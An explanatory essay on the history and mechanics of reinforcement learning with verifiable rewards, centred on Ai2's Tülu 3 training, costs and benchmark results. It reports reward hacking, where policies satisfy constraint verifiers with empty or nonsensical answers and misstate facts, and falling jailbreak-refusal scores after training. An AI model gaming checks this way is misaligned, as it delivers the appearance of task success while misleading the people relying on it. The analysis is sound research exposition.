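Lucky answers are especially common on multiple-choice questions. Blind guessing gets a fifth of them right, and the loop then trains on whatever reasoning came before the guess. Zelikman and colleagues found that making the sampling more random produced more correct answers with bad reasoning behind them, and on addition problems the written working became meaningless. This is worrying for RLVR, which depends on random sampling. But there was some evidence that STaR's reasoning had improved. In a small test on questions that GPT-J got right both before and after training, crowdworkers were 30 percent more likely to rank the later reasoning higher.

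### TRICE

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, did use random sampling. With their method, TRICE, the model also sometimes reached correct answers for the wrong reasons, but it still improved on most tasks. They suggest that their model, Google's PaLM 2-M, was stronger than GPT-J and wrote better reasoning from the start.

Their main complaint about STaR was that it gives up on hard questions. Let p be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Maximizing the average reward means maximizing p, while TRICE maximizes log p. The two are related by

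∇p = p · ∇ log p

so maximizing p scales down the update for each question by the model's current chance of solving it. A question it solves 1 percent of the time has a fiftieth of the weight of one it solves half the time. Maximizing log p removes that factor. (The RLVR objective averages the reward, so it also favors questions the model can already solve.)

TRICE stores one response for each question. At each step, the model writes a new response to a question, which replaces the stored one if its answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model trains on the stored response again, provided that one is correct. The model can therefore keep learning from a hard question after answering it correctly only once.

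With one refinement, TRICE also learns from wrong responses. If the model currently gets 80 percent of its answers right, a new correct response has a weight of 0.2 and a new wrong one a weight of −0.8. PPO would compute the same numbers as advantages if the reward were 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and its value model always predicted 0.8. Unlike PPO, TRICE also trains on the stored correct response at full weight after a wrong one.

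Phan and colleagues kept PaLM 2-M's weights fixed and trained only a "soft prompt", a series of input vectors placed before the question. They compared TRICE with STaR and with rejection sampling, which here means writing several responses to each question and training on the correct ones. They used GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly logical and common-sense tasks.

| Training method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | BIG-Bench Hard average (%) |
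|---|---|---|
| Imitating human-written solutions | 58.6 | not tested |
| STaR | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9 | 64.6 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 72.8 |

Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling, a simpler method, but its advantage is clear only on BIG-Bench Hard, where most tasks had just 150 training questions. On GSM8K, rejection sampling did better. Even when they started TRICE from better example solutions, it reached 77.7 percent, no better than rejection sampling.

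On GSM8K, TRICE and rejection sampling both beat training a model to imitate human-written solutions by more than 15 points, although those solutions contained far more information than an answer key. Phan and colleagues think imitation may put too much weight on style, because the wording of a solution takes many more bits to encode than the reasoning does. STaR did worse than imitation. It tended to memorize one round's responses and reproduce them in the next, and by the end it still had no correct response for about a fifth of the training questions, compared with 1.2 percent for TRICE.

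### Quiet-STaR

Two years after STaR, *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) dropped the questions and answer keys and trained Mistral 7B on ordinary web text. After every token, the model writes a short hidden "thought" and then predicts how the text continues. The reward for a thought is the log-probability the model then gives to the real continuation, minus the average for several thoughts at the same place. Training makes thoughts that help more than average more likely.

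Quiet-STaR raised the model's accuracy from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA, without training on either benchmark. The method is attractive because it can use any text, but it rewards thoughts for making the text more predictable, so a thought that helps predict a mistake on a web page also earns a reward. Quiet-STaR is therefore less closely related to RLVR than its name suggests.

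### Online reinforcement learning on math and code

In STaR, the model answers a large batch of questions and is finetuned before it answers again. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new rollouts for every update or every few updates, so it learns from what it currently gets right and wrong. Luong and colleagues did this with PPO in *ReFT* in January 2024. They first finetuned CodeLlama and Galactica models on worked solutions to math problems and then ran PPO with a reward based on whether the final answer matched the known one. This gave better results on GSM8K than supervised finetuning on the same questions.

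Rewarding correct answers needed little justification by October 2024, when *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) was first released. The paper used a binary reward for correctness and credited the idea to earlier work. It focused on PPO's value model, which is supposed to identify which parts of a solution helped.

VinePPO replaces the value model with more sampling. At each step of a solution, the current policy completes the solution nine times from that point, and the share of correct completions is the estimated value. If three of nine attempts starting before a step succeed and eight of nine starting after it succeed, the step has an advantage of 5/9, or about 0.56. Restarting partway through is easy with language because a program can feed the text so far back into the model, whereas a robot usually can't return to an earlier physical state.

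Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, two models pretrained partly on mathematics, after finetuning each on the GSM8K or MATH training set. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than ordinary PPO with both models on both benchmarks. It also beat GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same question. The extra sampling made each update up to five times slower for RhoMath and twice as slow for DeepSeekMath, but VinePPO needed fewer updates. It matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with RhoMath and two thirds of the time with DeepSeekMath.

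To see what was wrong with the value model, the paper estimated the true value of individual steps, using 256 completions for each. When the value model had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of the training. It looked well trained by a standard measure of overall fit, so the problem would have been easy to miss. A value model can probably fit well overall by telling easy problems from hard ones, without learning which steps matter.

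The standard PPO runs that served as VinePPO's baseline are at least as interesting for the history of RLVR as VinePPO itself, because they used a binary reward for correct answers to GSM8K and MATH questions, which is the core of what Tülu 3 would call RLVR. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned these runs using implementation advice from Huang and Ivison, so open RLHF work was already influencing training on checked answers before Tülu 3 came out.

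Gehring and colleagues took a similar approach to programming in *RLEF* (2024), basing the reward on running the model's code against tests. They trained Llama 3.1 models with PPO and let them see the test output and revise their programs before the final score. This improved the models' results on competitive programming problems. The training is more complicated than checking a single answer, since the model has to learn to use the feedback as well as write correct code.

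### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. The model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to do this productively. Performance improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason when answering.

The o1 announcement left out most of what another group would need to repeat the work, including the algorithm, the training problems and how OpenAI computed the reward. Checked answers plausibly played a large part, especially since DeepSeek-R1 later reached comparable results with them, but the announcement doesn't establish this. Lambert counts o1 among the first successful uses of RLVR, but this is his inference about a closed model.

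### How much of Tülu 3's method was new

In *Tülu 3*, published two months after the o1 announcement, Lambert and colleagues call RLVR "a novel method", but when comparing it with earlier work they describe it as a simplified form of methods such as STaR and TRICE, or of reinforcement learning from code execution. They say it differs in that it uses an existing PPO setup, runs entirely online with binary rewards, covers instruction following as well as math, and forms one part of a general post-training recipe.

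The training method was not new. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that VinePPO had already used correctness rewards to improve math skills. ReFT, which their discussion of earlier work on verifiable rewards doesn't mention, had combined PPO with answer checking ten months before Tülu 3. Tülu 3's training is also not quite "entirely online", because its asynchronous code uses rollouts that are one update old, though these are still far less out of date than the data in STaR.

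Tülu 3 has a better claim to novelty in covering several skills, though this depends on what counts as covering them. Phan and colleagues had applied TRICE to GSM8K and the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, but they tuned a separate soft prompt for each task. Tülu 3 trained a single model on several kinds of verifiable problem. It also rewarded the model for meeting constraints such as a minimum word count, which none of the earlier works described here had done.

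Tülu 3's strongest claim to novelty is its general recipe. In VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues started from math models and measured only math accuracy, so their results don't show whether training on correct answers damages a chatbot. Tülu 3 applied this training to a model that had already gone through supervised finetuning and DPO, then tested knowledge, coding, safety and chat as well as the skills it had trained. Lambert later gave a similar account of what was new. He writes that updating a model according to whether its answer is correct is "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning", and that the harder part was doing so while keeping the model's general abilities. He also says that earlier methods either didn't scale or sacrificed overall performance, but for VinePPO, at least, nobody seems to have measured whether overall performance suffered.

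The Tülu 3 team coined the term RLVR, but it is less clear who first used the method. ReFT is the earliest work discussed here that ran PPO on a language model with rewards from an answer key. If filtering responses and finetuning on the correct ones also counts, STaR used the method in 2022. STaR was inspired by expert iteration, a 2017 technique in which a fast learner repeatedly imitates a slower, stronger expert and then helps build a better one. OpenAI may have been training on checked answers well before it announced o1, but it hasn't published enough about that training to claim priority for a particular method.

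## November 2024: how Tülu 3 trained on verifiable rewards

Ai2 released Tülu 3 in November 2024 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A version with 405 billion followed at the end of January 2025 (AIwire, 2025). All three start from Llama 3.1, a family of pretrained models. Meta publishes the weights of these models but not their training data. Ai2 published its own additions, including the prompts and the training code. The front page of that code, *Welcome to Open Instruct*, links to the reward model and to separate 8B and 70B checkpoints for each of the three training stages, SFT, DPO and RLVR. Other groups can therefore repeat the RLVR stage from the same starting point without running the first two.

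### Two stages before reinforcement learning

For SFT, Lambert and colleagues collected about 939,000 prompts with answers, many from existing public datasets. For skills with little public data, such as precise instruction following, they had a language model write new prompts, each based on a different imaginary person so that the prompts varied. The data included many math problems with written solutions, which the model learned to imitate before any verifier was involved.

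The DPO stage used roughly 270,000 comparisons for the 8B model. Several language models answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and each comparison paired the best-graded answer with a worse one. Ivison and colleagues had suspected that DPO was weakened by learning from answers the policy would never have written. Including some answers from Tülu 3's own SFT checkpoint partly addresses this.

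Lambert and colleagues also changed the DPO loss to

−log σ((β/|chosen|) · log[π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − (β/|rejected|) · log[π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)])

where |chosen| and |rejected| are the numbers of tokens in the two answers. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so in ordinary DPO a long answer can build up a large log-ratio from many tiny changes. Dividing by the length turns the sum into an average per token. Averages are much smaller than sums, which is why β is 5 here and not 0.05 or 0.1. An answer of 400 tokens with a log-ratio of 8 contributes 5 × 8/400 = 0.1.

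### Learned rewards that Ai2 tried and dropped

The Tülu 3 team had hoped for better results from learned rewards. It trained a reward model on its preference data and ran PPO against it, but the average scores were similar to DPO's. PPO took 448 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for DPO, counting eight GPUs per machine. Ivison and colleagues had found a small advantage for PPO on Tülu 2, but one that size would hardly justify 14 times the compute.

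Lambert and colleagues also tried online DPO, mainly for math, but it brought no gain worth keeping. For rejection sampling, they generated several answers to each prompt with the model, used a reward model or a language model judge to select the best, and finetuned on those. The improvement was too small to justify the compute, and they suspected that the openly available judges weren't good enough at selecting answers.

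Rejection sampling had worked very well for Phan and colleagues on GSM8K, where they used the answer key to select responses. Their experiment and Tülu 3's used different models and tasks, so they aren't a clean comparison. But the contrast fits what Ivison and colleagues had seen with reward models and math, and it suggests that the weak part of Tülu 3's attempts was the learned model's judgment.

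Based on these results, Ai2 used DPO to train on preferences, where PPO offered too little benefit to justify the extra resources it required. It moved PPO to the last stage, where a program could supply the reward. This reasoning supports reinforcement learning on checked answers more strongly than it supports PPO in particular, because online DPO could also have used a verifier by pairing a right answer with a wrong one. Ai2 already had working PPO code and people who knew how to run it, which probably mattered as much as any theoretical merit.

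### The reward

In the last stage, an answer receives a reward of 10 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if it doesn't, minus the KL penalty. The reference model π_ref is the DPO checkpoint, so the KL penalty discourages the policy from losing what it learned in the first two stages. An answer that reaches the length limit without an end marker gets −10, whatever it contains.

A value model trained on these rewards estimates the chance of success on a scale of 0 to 10. Suppose it predicts 7 for a problem that the policy usually solves. Ignoring the KL penalty, a correct answer then has an advantage of +3, a wrong answer has −7, and an answer cut off at the length limit has −17, even if it was about to be correct.

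Huang and colleagues gave unfinished summaries a fixed score that was sometimes higher than a finished summary's score. A verifier avoids this problem because every finished answer gets at least 0 before the KL cost, which is always better than the −10 for an unfinished one.

Using a reward of 10 instead of 1 changes the balance between the verifier and the KL penalty. Multiplying the whole objective by a constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so a reward of 10 with β at 0.05 is equivalent to a reward of 1 with β at 0.005. With β at 0.05, raising the reward from 1 to 10 increases the factor by which the theoretically best policy favors correct answers from e^20 to e^200. Otherwise the choice matters little for PPO's updates, because the code rescales the advantages within each batch.

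Lambert and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.1, but none would make the penalty large enough to stop a fully optimized policy from abandoning the reference model's behavior if doing so produced correct answers. In practice, the policy stays close to the reference model because the updates are small and training is short. Lambert and colleagues also saved checkpoints every 40 to 100 steps and kept the one with the best scores on their development benchmarks, so they could use an earlier checkpoint if a run had begun to damage other skills.

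### From prompt to reward

The training set has 29,946 prompts, half of them math and half with constraints.

| Prompts | Number | What the verifier compares |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set | 7,473 | The last number in the answer with the answer key |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | The final expression, in standard notation, with the answer key |
| Instructions with constraints | 14,973 | The text of the answer with the constraint |

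For a GSM8K question such as the one about Beth's cookies, where the answer is 6, Ai2 puts eight worked examples before the question to get the model to write out its reasoning. It uses the same examples when testing models on GSM8K. According to Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*, the download page of the largest model, one marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's turn, and an end-of-text token closes the answer. The policy writes after the second marker until it produces that token or reaches 1,024 tokens.

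If the answer is finished, the verifier removes commas inside numbers and compares the last number with the answer key. When the key is 6, an answer ending "so each person gets 6 cookies" gets a reward of 10. One ending "each of the 16 people gets 6 cookies, with 0 left over" gets no reward, because its last number is 0. The verifier compares the numbers as text, so "6.00" doesn't match "6". Training with this rule teaches the model arithmetic, but also teaches it to end on a bare number.

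MATH answers take more work to check. Suppose the question asks for the sum of the solutions of 2x² − 7x + 3 = 0, which is 7/2. The policy can use up to 2,048 tokens, and it might put its answer in a box, state it in the closing phrase used in the worked examples, or end with a formula. The verifier looks for both the box and the closing phrase. If it finds neither, it takes the last formula in the text. It then converts the extracted answer to standard notation and compares it with the answer key.

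A match with any of the candidates is enough. An answer that boxes 3 and then gives 7/2 as the final answer would earn the full 10. Ai2 took this rule from its own testing code, where it keeps a model from losing points over formatting. In training, it lets the policy start learning math without first having to discover one particular format. But it would also reward the policy for giving two different answers, if the policy learned to do so.

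For the remaining prompts, Lambert and colleagues drew instructions at random from Tülu 2's finetuning data and added constraints of the types in IFEval. An invented example is "Describe a hiking boot for a shop's website. Your entire response should be in lowercase letters." The prompt comes with the name of a checking function instead of an answer key. In this case, the function compares the answer with a lowercase copy of itself, and the answer earns a reward of 10 if the two are identical.

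The function doesn't check whether the answer describes the boot. A good description with one capital letter scores 0, and "boot boot boot" scores 10. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Suppose the reference model would write "boot boot boot" once in ten trillion attempts, and the policy learned to write it every time. The log-ratio would be about 30, which at β = 0.05 would subtract only 1.5 points from the 10. The model is protected because it almost never samples such an answer, so PPO has nothing to reinforce. PPO is more likely to reinforce a bad habit the model already has, such as padding an answer to reach a minimum word count.

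Ai2 also evaluated Tülu 3 on the three benchmarks these verifiers are based on, and the math training prompts use the same layout as the test. Part of any gain on these benchmarks can therefore come from a better fit to the scoring program.

### PPO settings from the summarization replication

Lambert and colleagues list five implementation details for PPO, all of which are among the 25 that Huang and colleagues had described eight months earlier.

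| Detail in Tülu 3 | Number in the earlier list | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The value model starts as a copy of a reward model | 22 | The reward model no longer supplies the reward |
| Dropout is off | 7 | None |
| The program reshuffles the prompts after each pass | 21 | Prompts have answer keys or constraints |
| Unfinished answers get a fixed penalty | 23 | −10 instead of −1 |
| The program rescales advantages within a batch | 25 | None |

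The numerical settings are also close. Tülu 3 and the summarization work both made four passes over each batch, set the clipping limit ε to 0.2 and used the same smoothing for the advantages. Ivison and colleagues had found that more than one pass made training unstable. With four passes, clipping again affected the updates. The learning rate for the 8B model was a tenth of the one used for summaries. Tülu 3 sampled at a temperature of 1, drawing tokens according to the policy's own probabilities, while the summarization runs had used 0.7, which favors the likelier tokens. The higher temperature gives more varied answers, which suits RLVR because at least some of the rollouts need to be correct.

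Some of these details predate the replication by Huang and colleagues, who pieced them together from OpenAI's code and educated guesses. OpenAI reported training on a million summaries but had far fewer posts, so Huang and colleagues concluded that it had gone through the posts repeatedly, and they reshuffled the posts after each pass. They also noticed that OpenAI's released model always finished its summaries within the length limit, and inferred that it had been penalized for not finishing. Tülu 3 used both practices, reshuffling and penalizing unfinished responses, for math problems.

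Shengyi Huang and Hamish Ivison, who led the two open PPO studies of 2024, also worked on Tülu 3's reinforcement learning. According to the author lists on Ai2's code page, six of the nine people who wrote *Unpacking DPO and PPO* were among the 23 who wrote the Tülu 3 paper. Ai2 labels the earlier study "Tulu 2.5" on the same page.

### What the reward model was still for

Tülu 3's objective contains no learned reward, but the team still trained a reward model because the value model started as a copy of it. They reused the preference data from the DPO stage, so this required another training run but no new labels.

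The value model matters a great deal in this setup because of how PPO spreads the reward over the tokens. The verifier's reward arrives only at the end of the answer, and the smoothing parameter λ, which both groups set to 0.95, reduces its direct weight by 5 percent for every token further back. About 8 percent of that weight is left fifty tokens before the end, and 0.6 percent a hundred tokens before the end. The rest of the training signal for early tokens comes from changes in the value model's predictions from one token to the next. If those predictions don't distinguish promising starts from hopeless ones, the early tokens get almost no useful signal.

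A reward model is an odd starting point for that task. It has learned to score finished answers by how much a judge would like them, on a scale with an arbitrary zero, while the value model has to predict from unfinished text whether a program will accept the result. Huang and colleagues had recommended this initialization for a setting where both networks dealt with the same score. In RLVR, the value model has to learn a new scale and a partly different criterion. Starting from a network trained to judge answers rather than write them presumably still helps.

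The value model also didn't have to be as large as the policy. Ai2 lists one 8B reward model for both the 8B and 70B versions of Tülu 3. For the 405B version, the value model again had 8 billion parameters, about one fiftieth of the policy's size. This saved memory and compute, but it meant using a small model to evaluate the reasoning of a much larger one. Some earlier packages merged the policy and value model into one network, which would have made it impossible to use different sizes.

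### Separate GPUs for sampling and training

Like OpenRLHF, Tülu 3's training code uses some GPUs only for sampling, with vLLM, and the rest for training. The two groups work at the same time, so each batch comes from weights that are one update old when the policy trains on it, a delay that Noukhovitch and colleagues had found to do little harm. For example, while the training GPUs update the policy on batch 10, the sampling GPUs generate batch 11 with the weights from the update on batch 9.

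The 405B model strained this arrangement the most. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, but a machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs holds only 640, so sampling from a single copy of the model needed two machines. Ai2's *tulu 3 405B* describes a run on 32 machines with 256 GPUs in total. Sixteen GPUs did the sampling, each holding a slice of every weight matrix (tensor parallelism), and the other 240 did the training.

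That lopsided split makes sense given how much memory training needs. A common training setup stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. For 405 billion parameters, that is 6.5 terabytes, or the full memory of 81 GPUs, before counting the reference model or the intermediate results of the computation.

Ai2 reported that one round took about 550 seconds of sampling, 25 seconds to send the new weights to the samplers and 1,500 seconds of training. Sampling took nearly all the running time in Ivison and colleagues' PPO, but here training took almost three times as long as sampling, even though training had 15 times as many GPUs. The samplers would have been idle for most of each round, so running sampling and training at the same time shortened a round by only about a quarter, compared with the half that is possible when the two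 take equally long.

Ai2 reports that communication between GPUs also sometimes timed out during the large run, so someone had to monitor it closely. The team used only the MATH prompts for this run and had planned to train for longer, but it reached the limit of its compute. The released model is the last checkpoint the team saved, when accuracy on MATH was still rising.

### What the last stage cost

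| Model | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| 70B | 48 | 60 | 2,880 |
| 405B | 256 | 46 | 11,776 |

The GPU-hours are the product of the two middle columns. They cover only the final runs and exclude the reward model and the experiments used to choose the settings. They don't reliably show how the compute needed for RLVR grows with model size, because the 405B run used different prompts and stopped early.

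RLVR took more compute than SFT or DPO for the 8B model, but slightly less than SFT for the 70B model. The 8B run used 520 GPU-hours, about 16 times what DPO took in the team's comparison of algorithms and 2.7 times the 192 GPU-hours of the model's SFT stage (32 GPUs for 6 hours). SFT for the 70B model took 3,200 GPU-hours (64 GPUs for 50 hours). A university group with one eight-GPU machine could have repeated the 8B RLVR run in under three days, starting from the published DPO checkpoint.

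## What the verifiable-reward stage changed in Tülu 3

RLVR raised the 8B model's average score on Ai2's development benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.8, and the 70B model's from 75.9 to 76.0. Scores on some of the trained skills rose more, while safety scores fell. Before these final runs, Lambert and colleagues tested the main design choices in smaller experiments, using an earlier DPO checkpoint.

### Testing the design on GSM8K

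The simplest experiments each trained the model on GSM8K, MATH or constraint prompts alone. All three improved the model on the matching test, but its average over all benchmarks didn't always rise. Further experiments used GSM8K alone and changed one part of the method at a time. A run of about 100,000 answers went through the GSM8K training questions roughly 13 times.

| What varied | Options | Values of β | Better option |
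|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the value model | A reward model, or the DPO model | Six, from 0.001 to 0.1 | Reward model |
| Reward | Verifier alone, or verifier plus reward-model score | Six, from 0.001 to 0.1 | Verifier alone |
| Starting point of the policy | The DPO checkpoint, or the SFT checkpoint it came from | Four, from 0.01 to 0.1 | DPO, on test questions |

Starting the value model from a reward model gave the highest GSM8K test score and better averages than starting it from a copy of the DPO model, which produces token probabilities and has never learned to output a score. The reward model had learned from UltraFeedback's general requests, so it probably had no special knowledge of arithmetic. Its ability to turn a text into a single number may have been enough to make it the better starting point.

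Adding the reward model's score to the verifier's 10 or 0 lowered GSM8K scores and made the averages more erratic. When the policy nearly always solves a question, almost every answer gets the same 10, so most of the remaining differences in reward come from the reward model. This was probably common, since even the released 8B DPO model solves 84 percent of GSM8K test problems. In principle, the reward model could have helped by favoring clear explanations among the correct answers. The training commands in Ai2's *Tulu3 Reproduction* confirm that the final runs multiplied its score by zero.

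The policy reached the same reward on the training questions whether it started from the SFT or the DPO checkpoint. With the same β, the SFT runs had a larger KL divergence because the SFT model was weaker at GSM8K and had to change more. The SFT runs also usually did worse on the test questions. After 13 passes over the training questions, a policy may have partly memorized the answers, so equal training rewards don't show that two models are equally good at arithmetic.

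### Overoptimization with a verifier

Lowering β let the policy move further from its starting point, and the average score usually fell as the policy moved. At β = 0.001, a KL divergence of 100 subtracts only 0.1 points from the reward, while a correct answer adds 10. Larger changes didn't reliably improve the trained skill either, as runs with more divergence didn't necessarily receive more reward on GSM8K and MATH. The exception to the falling averages was the experiment with reward-model scores, where the run with the largest divergence had the highest average. Lambert and colleagues describe no repeat runs with different random seeds, so small differences between settings could be chance.

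In the summarization replication by Huang and colleagues, the overoptimized policy wrote bad summaries that the reward model scored highly. GSM8K's verifier is harder to exploit because it checks only whether the last number matches the answer key. Overoptimization there instead damaged skills the reward doesn't measure. A policy trained only on arithmetic gets no reward for staying good at coding or conversation, so only the KL penalty protects those skills.

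Constraint prompts are easier to exploit because their verifiers ignore most of the content. With β at 0.01, the policy satisfied the verifiers with answers that had no meaningful content. Lambert and colleagues contrast these with five answers from a run at β = 0.1, which they describe as not overoptimized. The five prompts each combine a question about the length of a pen in centimeters with a constraint. One answer sensibly gives 14 to 15.5 cm while avoiding three forbidden words. Another, which had to use the letter e 14 times, gives a length and states that the letter appears 14 times, but it appears 15 times.

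The prompt for the last of the five answers asked for five paragraphs with dividers between them. The policy wrote only "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to 5. So even the largest β in this experiment didn't prevent empty answers. The prompts may have encouraged them, because Ai2 combined instructions and constraints at random. A language model can't measure a pen, so there was little useful content to write, and the constraint was the only part of the task it could fully satisfy.

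### Gains at 8B and 70B

Lambert and colleagues combined all three kinds of prompts for the final runs. At 8B, they tried starting from two DPO checkpoints and tested values of β up to 0.15. The released model used β = 0.05.

| Benchmark | 8B, DPO | 8B, RLVR | 70B, DPO | 70B, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
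| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 33.5 | 34.5 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.7 | 68.2 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.1 | 55.0 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 65.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 62.5 | 62.6 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| HumanEval+ (coding, stricter tests) | 78.6 | 79.2 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
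| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The three benchmarks that RLVR trained for account for the whole gain in the average. At 8B, scores on those three rose by a total of 6.3 points, while scores on the other nine fell by a net 1.6. At 70B, the three rose by a total of 1.3 points and the other nine fell by a net 0.8. RLVR therefore did little harm to the model's general abilities, but there is no sign that it improved them.

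The 3.3-point gain on GSM8K at 8B is unlikely to be due to chance, since the test has more than 1,000 questions. The evidence for a gain on IFEval is much weaker. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the gains of 1.3 points at 8B and 0.6 points at 70B correspond to seven and three more correct answers. The standard error of a single IFEval score at this level is about 1.6 points, which is larger than either gain.

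Checkpoint selection may also have exaggerated some of the 8B model's gains. Lambert and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval. The best of many noisy scores is often partly lucky, so the gains on these two benchmarks are probably somewhat too high. GSM8K wasn't used to choose the checkpoint, which makes its gain more trustworthy. Some 8B runs scored up to 89.4 on GSM8K and up to 84.8 on IFEval, each about two points above the released model, but these runs tended to do worse on other benchmarks.

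At 70B, RLVR hardly changed the model. The KL divergence from the DPO checkpoint stayed well below 1 throughout training. The divergence is an average log-ratio, so the policy's answers were, on average, less than 2.7 times as likely as before. Lambert and colleagues suspect the cause was the learning rate, which was a third of the 8B model's. A higher rate had made the divergence rise sharply early in training and the average score drop. They think GSM8K didn't improve because the model was already close to the maximum score, but that explanation is less convincing for MATH, where the model still got more than a third of the problems wrong.

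The Tülu 3 paper lists β, the KL penalty coefficient, as 0.07 for the 70B run in one place and 0.7 in another. A penalty ten times as strong could explain why the policy changed so little. But Ai2's command for the run uses 0.07, so 0.7 is probably a typo, and the low learning rate is still the more likely cause of the small change.

The averages also vary within the paper. Its summary tables list 65.1 for the finished 8B model and 76.2 for the 70B model, instead of 64.8 and 76.0. The whole difference comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where both models score 3 points higher in the summary tables. The DPO scores differ between tables by about the same amount, so the estimated gain from RLVR barely changes, but an unexplained difference in testing can evidently change the average by almost as much as RLVR did. The paper also labels the same IFEval scores "strict" in one table and "loose" in another.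 According to its description of the test, Ai2 used the loose version.

### Benchmarks kept out of development

The Tülu 3 team repeatedly used the development benchmarks to choose data and settings, so it might have fitted the model to those particular tests. To check for this, the team kept other benchmarks for the same skills unseen until the end.

| Unseen benchmark | 8B, DPO | 8B, RLVR | 70B, DPO | 70B, RLVR |
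|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.2 | 35.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| AGIEval English (entrance exams) | 61.8 | 59.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 33.0 | 35.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| BigCodeBench, hard subset | 9.5 | 7.4 | 23.0 | 21.6 |
| IFEval-OOD (new constraints) | 23.9 | 24.3 | 26.4 | 27.8 |
| Average | 31.9 | 32.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

Without GPQA, the 8B average would have fallen by about half a point instead of rising. RLVR included no science questions and GPQA is a fairly small test, so the GPQA gain may be partly chance. The coding losses are small. On the hard subset of BigCodeBench, which has only 148 tasks, the 8B model solved three fewer after RLVR and the 70B model two fewer.

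The math results are more favorable to RLVR. DPO had raised the 8B model's score on MATH by 10.5 points but its score on DeepMind Mathematics by only 0.7. RLVR then added 1.7 points on MATH and 2.4 on DeepMind Mathematics, so its smaller gain on MATH transferred better. Formatting may explain some of this difference. Lambert and colleagues found that their models often used the typesetting language LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it wasn't needed. This interfered with the reasoning and sometimes kept the grading program from finding the answer.

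IFEval-OOD (for "out of distribution") tests whether a model can follow constraints in general or has only learned the 25 types in IFEval. Lambert and colleagues wrote and collected 52 new constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They attached most of these to real user requests, and human annotators checked that each combination made sense. RLVR raised the 8B model's score by 0.4 points and the 70B model's by 1.4. The finished models met the new constraints only about a quarter of the time, compared with more than 80 percent on IFEval.

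The new constraints could be harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the models overfitted to IFEval. A comparison with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's finetuned version of the same base model, is better evidence of overfitting, because that model scores 1.8 points lower than Tülu 3 8B on IFEval but 1.8 points higher on IFEval-OOD. Removing the synthetic data that Ai2 had generated with imaginary personas from the SFT data lowered IFEval from 72.8 to 53.6, while IFEval-OOD went from 17.6 to 18.0. Practice on the familiar types of constraint therefore didn't improve performance on the new ones. Much of the overfitting happened before RLVR, which then trained on the same 25 types. Ai2 later returned to the problem with IFBench, another benchmark of unfamiliar constraints.

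Llama 3.1 Instruct also did better than Tülu 3 on the unseen benchmarks overall. With two more benchmarks included, it averaged 36.4 to Tülu 3's 34.2 at 8B, and 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B. Tülu 3 was ahead at both sizes on the development benchmarks. Nobody outside Meta knows whether Meta used any of the "unseen" tests in development, so the comparison may favor Llama.

### Safety

Most of the 1.7-point fall in the 8B model's safety score comes from one of the six tests, Do-Anything-Now. It consists of 300 harmful requests embedded in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to keep a model from refusing. The model refused 69.7 percent of these requests before RLVR and 62.0 percent after, or 23 fewer. Its score also fell by 2.3 points on WildJailbreakTest and 1.5 on JailbreakTrigger, two other tests with adversarial prompts. On HarmBench, where the requests for harmful content are more direct, its score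 rose from 94.4 to 94.7.

DPO lowered safety scores more than RLVR did. The 8B model's safety score fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO, with its Do-Anything-Now score falling from 88.3 to 69.7. The 70B model's safety score fell from 94.4 after SFT to 89.0 after DPO and 88.3 after RLVR. The largest part of the drop during RLVR came from XSTest, which measures both refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones that look unsafe, so the score alone doesn't show which of the two got worse.

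Lambert and colleagues don't test what caused the fall in safety scores. General drift is one possibility, since RLVR had no safety prompts and gave no reward for refusing. The constraint prompts may also have contributed. Half the training set rewarded the policy for following detailed instructions exactly, whatever else the answer contained, and a jailbreak is often a set of detailed instructions. The 405B model trained on math alone, and its safety score rose from 85.5 to 86.7. This fits the second explanation, but the 405B run differed in too many other ways to confirm it. A run on the 8B model without the constraint prompts would be a better test.

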